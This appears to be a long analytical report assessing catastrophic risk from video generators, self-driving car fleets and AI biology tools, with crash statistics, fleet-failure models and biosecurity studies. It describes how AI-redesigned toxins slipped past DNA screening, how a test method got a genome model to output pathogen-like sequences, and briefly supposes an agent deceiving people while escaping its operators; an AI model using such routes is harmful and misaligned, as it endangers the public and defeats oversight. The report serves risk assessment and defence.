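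Image and video generators differ from the capabilities that developers track mainly because they have no direct way to cause a catastrophe. A model that exploits software flaws can shut down a hospital's computers by itself, while an image model produces a file that has no effect until somebody looks at it. An image model does not pursue goals, and it cannot copy itself or resist being switched off. An agent might use one to deceive people while escaping its operators, but the planning would come from the agent.

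Any route from a picture to mass death therefore depends on what people believe and then do. There are at least three such routes.

### A fabricated video in a nuclear crisis

Suppose two countries with nuclear weapons are already exchanging artillery fire. A fabricated video could lead to catastrophe in five steps:

1. Someone releases a convincing video of a general on one side ordering a nuclear attack.
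2. It reaches the other side's leaders, or a public that demands action, before anyone exposes it.
3. The leaders' other sources of information do not contradict it, or the leaders ignore them.
4. They order a nuclear strike that they cannot recall.
5. The other side retaliates and the war grows.

Governments have checks at the third step because false alarms are an old problem. In November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack after data from a training exercise entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radar directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. That false evidence came from inside the warning system, which made it far more credible than a video on social media would be.

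Fake images and videos have already appeared in wartime and in financial markets, with small effects. In March 2022, hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It looked crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it in a video of his own. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved US share prices before officials said there had been none.

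In a more worrying case from December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister believed a fake news article in which Israel appeared to threaten a nuclear attack. He responded with a veiled threat, publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Nothing came of it. The case supports the worry about deception in a crisis, but it involved no pictures, which suggests that such deception doesn't require video.

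Fake video could still add some risk. A fake about intentions is harder to disprove than a fake about events, because radar can show that no missile is in the air but not that a general has no plan to launch one. Leaders who knew a video was false might also still face a furious public that believed it. The danger would be greatest if a government or a skilled group combined the video with stolen documents and a hacked official channel, though an operation that large could probably cause confusion without the video.

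This route is possible, but it requires an existing crisis and several failures by people who have strong reasons to check. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how often these would coincide.

### When people stop believing recordings

In the second, slower route, fakes become so common that people stop treating any recording as evidence. Voters, courts and governments can then no longer agree on what has happened, and a country fails to respond to a pandemic, or a disputed election turns into civil war. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude that they can't know what to believe, and so believe nothing. The political scientist Ernesto Calvo expects AI images and videos to make voters care less about factual accuracy in the long run (Texas Tribune, 2026).

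For this to become a catastrophe, people would also have to lose faith in most other kinds of evidence. A health ministry counts deaths from hospital records, and election officials can recount paper ballots. Societies also held trials and elections before photography existed, relying on witnesses and on documents that anyone could forge. They asked where a document came from and whether its source had been honest before. People can ask the same about a video, and some cameras now attach a digital signature that helps show where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it.

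Those checks work only if enough people trust the institutions that run them. That trust can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes the second route very hard to test. If distrust grows over the next ten years, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of fake videos from those of partisan media, economic trouble or real official dishonesty.

The third route does not require a fake. A genuine recording reveals a massacre, a stolen election or preparations for war, and the people responsible dismiss it as AI-generated. If enough of the public believes them or is unsure, nobody stops them. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

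In an early example from Gabon, President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight after a stroke, gave a video speech at the end of 2018. He looked so stiff that some opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers cited the speech as a reason to doubt that he could govern and attempted a coup, which failed within hours. Later forensic analyses found no sign that the video was fake. The soldiers might well have acted anyway, since the president's health was a real issue.

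*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a true scandal misinformation gained support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly not when participants had seen it on video. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a realistic video from a written description. Volunteers in the 2026 study by Shykula and colleagues already rejected about a quarter of real clips, though they knew some clips were fake.

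Several independent recordings of an event are harder to dismiss than one, and investigators can compare them with satellite images and witness accounts. Governments can also agree in advance on how to communicate. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has carried written messages since 1963, and each side trusts a message because it arrives on that line. Governments that share such a line are less likely to mistake a genuine reassurance for a fake in a crisis.

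### Does the danger lie in the pictures?

Many fears about synthetic video assume that people find video far more persuasive than text. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, which reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 political clips. For each clip, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. Those who watched the video were more likely to believe that the event had happened than those who read the transcript, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing attitudes or intentions.

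Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025, *Journal of Politics*) tested fabricated scandals. Their fake videos convinced nearly half of viewers, but audio and text versions of the same scandals were about as convincing. The videos were less polished than today's, so a new experiment might show a larger difference between video and the other formats.

A campaign to change how people vote gains little from video if text changes attitudes almost as well. Video may matter more in a nuclear crisis, where leaders must decide whether something has really happened, because Wittenberg and colleagues found that its advantage over text was clearer for belief than for attitudes.

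Experiments with chatbots found larger effects on attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41% and 52% more, respectively, than short messages written by the same models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use facts and evidence also made it more persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

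*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters before real elections. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in studies of earlier elections. Similar experiments with more than 3,600 people in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models were much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts.

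These effects are large for political persuasion, but they are far from mind control. A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will probably still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to talk with a chatbot for several minutes, and most voters would not give a campaign that much time. But both studies used models that are now well out of date, and millions of people already ask chatbots for advice without any campaign recruiting them.

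The chatbots in these studies had no face or voice. They persuaded people by choosing arguments and answering objections, which video generators do not do. If developers should track persuasion as a danger, as some of them think, it makes more sense to look for it in language models than in video generators.

However, companies increasingly combine the two technologies in one product. Grok already generates both text and images, and a company could give a chatbot a realistic face that talks to each user. A familiar face might make people trust the chatbot more or talk to it longer. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups the same conversation, one as text and the other with a synthetic speaker.

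### Applying the five criteria

The documented harms meet some of OpenAI's five criteria. The causal path from an image generator to a sexual image is obvious, and testers can easily measure whether a generator will make one. But these cases do not reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. It is less clear how the criteria apply to harms that come from changing what people believe.

| Criterion | Fabricated video in a nuclear crisis | Loss of shared evidence, including real recordings dismissed as fake |
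|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, but several checks must fail | Only in outline |
| Measurable | Poorly, since tests of students say little about leaders with other intelligence | Poorly, since distrust has many causes |
| Severe | Yes, if nuclear war follows | Possibly, if institutions fail in an emergency |
| Net new since 2021 | For individuals and small groups, less so for governments | Partly, because fakes are now cheap and common |
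| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Slow, but possibly hard to reverse |

The "net new" row depends on who makes the fake. In 2021, making a convincing series of fake Tom Cruise videos required a visual effects artist and a skilled impersonator, both of whom a government could have hired. Today one person can do similar work with a subscription to a video generator, so the number of people who could interfere in a crisis has grown much more than the abilities of the most dangerous among them.

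Image and video generators do not qualify for OpenAI's tracked list because a capability must meet all five criteria. Excluding them seems right, leaving aside whether video models could help train more dangerous agents. But the risk that a fabricated video leads officials to order an attack during a crisis fails the criteria mainly because it is hard to measure, which does not make it unlikely. Governments could learn more by running simulated crises in which some teams of officials see a fabricated video and others read the same false claim. If the teams that saw the video ordered attacks more often, video generators would deserve much more attention than they get now.

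## Do self-driving cars contribute to catastrophic risk?

A self-driving car, unlike an image generator, can kill someone directly. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect nearby objects, and its software classifies them, predicts where they will go, plans a path and steers or brakes. A mistake at any stage can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. According to *Savvy* (2024), a paper on designing trustworthy vehicles, the sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not call for braking until 1.3 seconds before the impact, and the car's emergency braking was off.

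Few people think that self-driving cars could end civilisation, because each one can do only limited harm. A single vehicle can still kill many people, as in 2016, when a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86. But a vehicle can harm only people near its route, and a self-driving car can only steer, accelerate and brake. It cannot copy itself or acquire money and computing power. It also seems to lack what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, so it does nothing to resist when a regulator orders it off the road.

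### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 (82%) fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The company counts its own crashes from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights the human data towards the districts where its cars drive most, because some districts are more dangerous. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because police never hear about roughly 32% of them.

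| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo stands to gain from these results, but it publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The results also don't depend much on the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the airbag comparison doesn't use it.

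The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both studies find a large benefit overall, and their Austin results don't contradict each other because they count different kinds of crash over different periods.

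Neither study provides much evidence about rare events. In a typical recent year, about 40,000 people die on US roads over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 271 million miles, so one bad crash could change the comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

Disasters involving many cars are even harder to rule out. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 271 million miles, that is one disaster every 90 million miles, which a fleet driving five million miles a week would cover in about four months. The true rate could be even higher, because this calculation treats each mile as an independent test, but all the cars run similar software. A fault that appears only during an earthquake would not show up in any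 number of ordinary miles.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too little on them. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Two incidents led to the decision, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

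Waymo also filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix and keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one car had a collision after it followed an officer's directions and then something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had updated the software before it filed that recall.

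This doesn't refute the 82% figure, which covers other roads and counts injuries, but it shows that a regulator can restrict a driving system within days. Nobody could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A recall may not fix the problem, though. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update.

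### When a whole fleet fails at once

The recalls cover every car because the cars share their software. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but a bad software update could affect cars in Phoenix and Atlanta at the same moment.

Average crash rates can hide the difference between independent failures and failures with a shared cause. Suppose a company has 5,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing on any given day. The average is one failure per day whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more cars fail on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If they all come from one shared fault, all 5,000 cars fail together about once every 5,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

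On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped at the same time, some of them on overpasses, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The cars were run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu. Reuters reports that the police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. Wang notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

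An outside event can also stop many cars. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Stopping is usually sensible when one car cannot handle a situation, but people could die if hundreds of cars stopped in front of ambulances.

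An attacker could cause a similar failure on purpose. In 2015 security researchers turned off a Jeep's engine over the internet while someone was driving the car, using a flaw in UConnect, the software behind its entertainment and internet features. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to stop hackers from taking over the engine, steering and other systems. The company knew of no injuries from the flaw (Fortune, 2015). The recall covered about a million more vehicles than the company had first identified as needing the fix (Carrier Management, 2015).

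The Jeeps had human drivers, so this danger came from the internet connection, not from AI. Driverless cars make it worse in one way, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. Remote updates let Waymo repair its whole fleet without waiting for owners to visit a garage, but an intruder who gained control of the update system might be able to reach the whole fleet too. AI that is good at hacking could make such an intrusion easier. That part of the risk comes from the hacking ability, which developers already track, and would exist even if a person drove every car.

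### How many stopped cars would block a city?

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled what would happen if a hacker suddenly disabled many cars. A road becomes impassable when stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are so close together that no other car can weave between them. For a road with two lanes, the probability is:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^((Lρ)²)

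Here *L* is the length of the road, *ρ* is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, and *s* is the gap a moving car needs, which the researchers set at 14 metres. The term (s/L)(2 − s/L) is the chance that a given pair of disabled cars, one from each lane, blocks the road, and (Lρ)² is the number of such pairs. On a one-kilometre road with six disabled cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs, each with a 2.8% chance of blocking the road, so the probability that the road is blocked is about 64%. With twelve disabled cars in each lane, there are four times as many pairs and the probability rises to 98%.

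When the researchers applied this to a map of Manhattan, the street network broke into separate pieces at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Each of the four largest carmakers had built about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If a hacker disabled all the cars from one of them at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be more than 40%, rising to more than 95% if the hacker disabled all the cars from two.

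Current robotaxi fleets are too small to disconnect a city's street network by chance. Waymo averages about 300 cars per city across 15 cities. In the model, 2,500 disabled cars left more than 95% of Manhattan's streets connected, although in one simulation they blocked over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood south of Central Park.

An attacker who could choose where the cars stopped would need fewer of them. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) found that almost 80% of the fastest routes in Boston pass through 5% of its junctions. If cars blocked those junctions at rush hour, stopped traffic would fill half the city in two to four hours. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the model assumes people keep setting off at the normal rate and includes no tow trucks. Neither study estimated how many people would die.

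### From stopped cars to deaths

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

Deaths = N × m × f × d

*N* is the size of the fleet, *m* is the share of cars moving when the fault occurs, *f* is the share of the fleet affected, and *d* is the average number of deaths per affected moving car. The table assumes that half the cars are moving. It also assumes one death for every 10,000 cars that stop safely, including deaths from delayed ambulances, and one for every 50 cars that lose their brakes. Both values of *d* are guesses. The Wuhan incident is consistent with the lower one, but it involved only a hundred or so cars, too few to confirm it.

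| Fleet size | Share affected | Affected cars in motion | Deaths if cars stop | Deaths if brakes fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,488 (Waymo's fleet) | 100% | 2,244 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 50,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1.4 million (the size of the Jeep recall) | 100% | 700,000 | 70 | 14,000 |

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, which is a useful yardstick although the law does not cover driving systems. Even if every moving car in Waymo's present fleet lost its brakes, the deaths alone would fall just short of that threshold. In a fleet of 100,000, deaths would pass it if slightly more than 5% of the cars lost their brakes. If the fault only made cars stop, it would have to affect more than a million of them.

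Companies can lower *f* by installing each update on a few cars first and waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. Vivek and colleagues also suggest dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks, so that breaking into one would reach only 5% of them. In their model, this cuts the chance that a single intrusion disrupts the whole city to less than 10%.

Causing extinction would take far more than reaching the 50-death threshold. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles. If all of them were driverless, half were moving and every one lost its brakes at once, the same assumptions would give 15 million deaths, or about 0.2% of humanity. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would require the same fault in vehicles from many competing companies. The survivors could stop using the cars. A long stoppage might kill more people than the crashes if driverless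 lorries delivered all the food and few people could still drive, but people would have time to find other ways to move supplies.

### Deaths per year or deaths per incident?

About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or about 110 a day, but a crash that kills even ten people is rare. Human driving therefore looks harmless under a test that counts only single incidents with more than 50 deaths, even though its yearly toll is terrible.

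Driverless cars could reverse this. Suppose they replaced all human drivers in the United States and cut deaths by 80%, to 8,000 a year, a reduction that Waymo's data cannot yet support. Suppose also that once a decade a shared fault killed 14,000 people. The average toll would be 9,400 a year, less than a quarter of today's. But the country would have gone from no crashes above California's threshold to one disaster a decade at 280 times that threshold. These disasters would have to kill more than 320,000 people per decade to raise average yearly deaths above today's level.

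The yearly death toll is the better guide to whether self-driving cars should be on the road, because a death in an ordinary crash matters as much as a death in a disaster. The possible toll of a single incident is still useful for deciding which precautions to require, because hospitals can treat the victims of ordinary crashes across a whole country but could not cope with thousands of casualties in an hour. Regulators could therefore allow a fleet because it saves lives overall, while requiring separate networks and gradual updates to limit the harm from any one incident.

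### From cars to weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Grey and Segerie count such weapons as a form of misuse and worry that they remove human oversight from decisions to kill. A weapon that moves by itself must do many of the same things as a driverless car, such as recognising people, tracking moving objects and finding a route around obstacles. The two also share some history. In 2004 and 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles, partly because the military wanted such vehicles. The leader of the team that won in 2005 went on to start the Google project that became Waymo.

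Not all self-driving technology can be reused in weapons. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped, and they can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. An army may have no up-to-date map of a battlefield, and the enemy will try to jam its communications. A car only needs to detect that a person is in the way, but a weapon that follows the laws of war must distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering. Training a system to avoid pedestrians does not teach it to do that. Small flying drones are often a more practical basis for a weapon than cars, and they can use cameras and image recognition developed for other purposes.

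Most of the added risk therefore comes from arming a machine, because killing is then what it is designed to do rather than the result of a failure. If a fleet of 4,488 armed machines attacked by mistake while half were active, and each active machine killed one person, 2,244 people would die, compared with 45 in the brake failure above. The machines might have learned to recognise people by the same methods as the taxis, but somebody would also have had to give them weapons, rules for choosing targets and permission to fire. Requiring a person to approve each attack would address this danger far more directly than limiting driverless taxis.

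The main exception is an attack in which someone hacks a fleet and steers the cars into crowds, which could happen without any government deciding to arm them. Driverless cars add to the risk here because one attacker could control many vehicles at once without finding a driver for each. Secure updates, separate networks and a way to stop the cars that does not depend on the hacked system would reduce the danger while keeping the cars' safety benefits.

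## Does protein-structure prediction contribute to catastrophic risk?

People worry about AI that works on biology because a contagious virus can spread from one person to every country. The best-known example of such AI is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Predicting a protein's shape, designing a new protein and writing a whole genome are separate tasks, though discussions of "biological AI" often treat them as one ability. The evidence of danger differs for each task.

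### Three kinds of biology model

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines how the chain folds and what the protein can do. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 proteins whose shapes were already known from laboratory work. It takes the order of a protein's amino acids and returns a predicted shape, with a reliability score for each part.

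A protein design tool works in reverse. The user specifies a shape, or a target such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell, and the tool proposes chains that should fold into that shape or stick to that target. Design tools grew partly out of prediction tools. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the scientific bodies that advise the US government, explains that the design tool RFdiffusion combines a structure predictor with diffusion, the method behind most image generators.

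A genome model learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. It can continue a partial sequence or estimate whether a mutation is likely to do damage. Writing a genome is harder than designing a protein because a genome holds the instructions for many proteins, which must work together.

| Task | What the user enters | What the model returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | A protein's amino acid sequence | Its probable shape | AlphaFold |
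| Protein design | A shape or a target | New sequences that may fit it | RFdiffusion |
| Genome generation | Some DNA | More DNA, up to a small genome | Evo 2 |

### From a predicted shape to a weapon

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) divides the route to a biological attack into stages. Someone with a harmful intention forms an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and successfully releases it. AlphaFold can help with only part of the early stages. Knowing the shape of a viral protein may help a scientist understand how the virus enters a cell, but it does not show whether an altered virus would survive, make people ill or spread between them.

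Drug companies have a similar problem, even though they work legally and with large budgets. Peppin and colleagues cite several studies in which AlphaFold's predictions worked less well than laboratory structures for calculating how a drug would attach to a protein. One reason is that AlphaFold relies on learned patterns and includes little physics or chemistry, so it cannot account for acidity or temperature. Unlike a drug company, a terrorist would not need to prove that a product was safe, but would have to work in secret and with far fewer people.

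AlphaFold's predictions have been public since 2021 and now cover more than 200 million proteins. Any help they give an attacker is already available, so restricting the next structure predictor would deny attackers only its improvements over current ones.

### More attackers or worse attacks?

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tool" for systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models and biological design tools increase risk in different ways. A language model can explain existing knowledge to people who lack it, so it may increase the number of people able to cause harm. A design tool is of little use to a beginner but may let an expert make something worse than anything available today.

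OpenAI draws nearly the same distinction in its biology thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it can help people with basic training make known threats, and the Critical threshold if it can help experts make new ones.

The two effects multiply. In simplified form:

Expected harm = number of capable people × chance that each one attacks × average harm per attack

If language models made five times as many people capable of an attack, and design tools doubled the harm of an average attack, the expected harm would be ten times as great, all else being equal. Sandbrink is mainly concerned about this combination, in which a chatbot helps a less skilled person use a powerful design tool and then physically make what they designed.

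According to one hypothesis, natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, partly because very ill hosts meet fewer people. Sandbrink thinks design tools might eventually overcome this trade-off and even produce a pathogen that threatens human survival. Governments might also find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made them more predictable. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops.

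In 2023 Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative. Since then, researchers have tested some of the steps they depend on.

### Toxic molecules and DNA orders

The most famous experiment involved small molecules, which are far simpler than proteins. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether their drug-discovery model could propose poisons. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be toxic enough for a weapon. They included the nerve agent VX and some new molecules with higher predicted toxicity.

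The study shows that software for finding medicines can also suggest poisons. The researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules, so they could not test how many would work. Chemists already knew of nerve agents that could kill many people, and an attacker's harder problem is to make and spread enough of one.

The equivalent worry about proteins involves companies that make DNA to order for biologists. Many of these companies first compare the requested sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. A design tool can rewrite a toxic protein in different amino acids while keeping a similar shape. The new version might still be toxic, but screening software might not recognise it.

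Researchers at Microsoft tested whether harmful proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. They generated more than 70,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and ran them through the software. In their first test, on versions of one toxin, most could have passed unnoticed. The researchers told the suppliers privately and spent ten months working with them on a fix, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to have kept their function.

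Microsoft's team never made the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A rewritten protein can have the right predicted shape and still not work. But the experiment found a weakness in screening, and the repair shows that defenders can fix one quickly if researchers report it before an attacker uses it. Companies can also check who the customer is, which works even if the sequence looks unfamiliar.

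The White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, who must check both customers and sequences. The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, who are the more likely source of an attack. A law could close this gap, and earlier in the year scientists and companies, including some AI developers, had asked Congress to make screening compulsory.

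### Viruses written by a model

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute reported the first working genomes designed by AI. They used the institute's Evo models to write new versions of ΦX174, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and is harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted the natural virus, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame the resistance of three bacterial strains to the natural one. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

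These results are stronger evidence than a computer score because the viruses grew. But ΦX174 is an unusually easy case. It has about 5,400 letters of DNA and 11 genes, and biologists have studied it for decades. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, though length is probably the smaller difference. A phage in a dish only has to infect bacteria, which researchers can check safely within hours. A human pathogen has to survive the immune system and spread between people, and no quick, safe test can show that it will.

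About 5% of the designs worked, so a team would need to test around 20 for each success. This is easy with phages, but it would be a serious obstacle if every test were slow and dangerous. The success rate for a human virus would probably also be much lower.

The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025 for anyone to download. Because it anticipated misuse, it had trained the model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. The model performed poorly on these viruses, as the developers intended, at least at first.

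Other researchers have tested how well it holds. James Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses. It could also identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, but it scored only 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. GeneBreaker (2025), a method for testing genome models, got the largest version of Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling known pathogens in up to 60% of attempts.

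The result of Black and colleagues matters more in the long run than the GeneBreaker result, though the latter sounds more alarming. It suggests that a skilled user can put back part of what a developer left out, whereas a sequence that closely resembles a known pathogen adds little when the original is already in public databases. Black and colleagues restored only a weak ability to make predictions, and neither study showed that Evo 2 could write a working human virus. Leaving out data therefore makes misuse harder without preventing it. It also makes the model less useful to scientists who want to predict dangerous mutations.

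### When a general-purpose model designs proteins

Until recently, designing a protein required specialised software and someone who knew how to use it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models could do much of the expert's work. Staff wrote general instructions for a design project, and Claude then worked for one or two days, making every design decision without human input. It researched each target, installed freely available design tools, ran them and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) stuck to their targets (also reported in Vonk, 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

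In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that designed protein structures and sequences themselves, using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test.

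Specialised tools still seem to be ahead. Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, reports that between 36% and 88% of the small proteins it designed with its 2026 model bound to their targets. The projects had different targets and tests, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they give an idea of how much laboratory work remains. At 11%, a team tests about nine designs for each one that binds, while at 88% the first design usually binds.

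Binding is also a smaller achievement than making a medicine or a toxin, because a protein can bind to its target without affecting the body. None of these projects tried to design anything harmful.

Chatbots that can operate design tools matter for catastrophic risk because they bring those tools within reach of beginners, which weakens Sandbrink's distinction between the two. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out protein design projects and rebuild published biology tools. SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, so ordinary users would have had less help. If a model can rebuild a tool from its published description, restricting downloads of that tool gives less protection than it used to.

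After a protein is designed, someone still has to make it. Anthropic's designs became real proteins only because outside laboratories agreed to make them. As design gets easier, checks by laboratories and DNA suppliers therefore become more important.

### How many biology tools are dangerous?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biology tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of them in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most of these tools probably deserve little attention. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, focuses on tools that help with design, engineering and experiment planning, especially when AI agents operate them. Tools for harmless classification or quality control are not its main concern.

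In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index covering 57 of the most advanced AI-enabled biological tools. They put 13 in the highest risk category, and more than half of those were freely available. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index is based on how useful a tool's abilities would be for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it.

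The index is useful evidence that the risk is concentrated. If the ratings are right, a government could closely monitor a few dozen tools and leave the rest alone. The index does not name the rated tools, which avoids pointing attackers to them but also keeps outside scientists from checking whether the 13 deserve their rating. The scores also reflect judgements about what the tools could do, since nobody has tried to build a weapon with them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues the work.

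### The sceptical case

In 2025 the National Academies considered three ways a malicious person might use a biology model. It found that existing tools could design or redesign toxins, but the harm would probably stay local because toxins do not spread from person to person. The tools might also help predict a few features related to how severe a disease a pathogen causes, though not reliably. No existing tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data good enough to train one that could.

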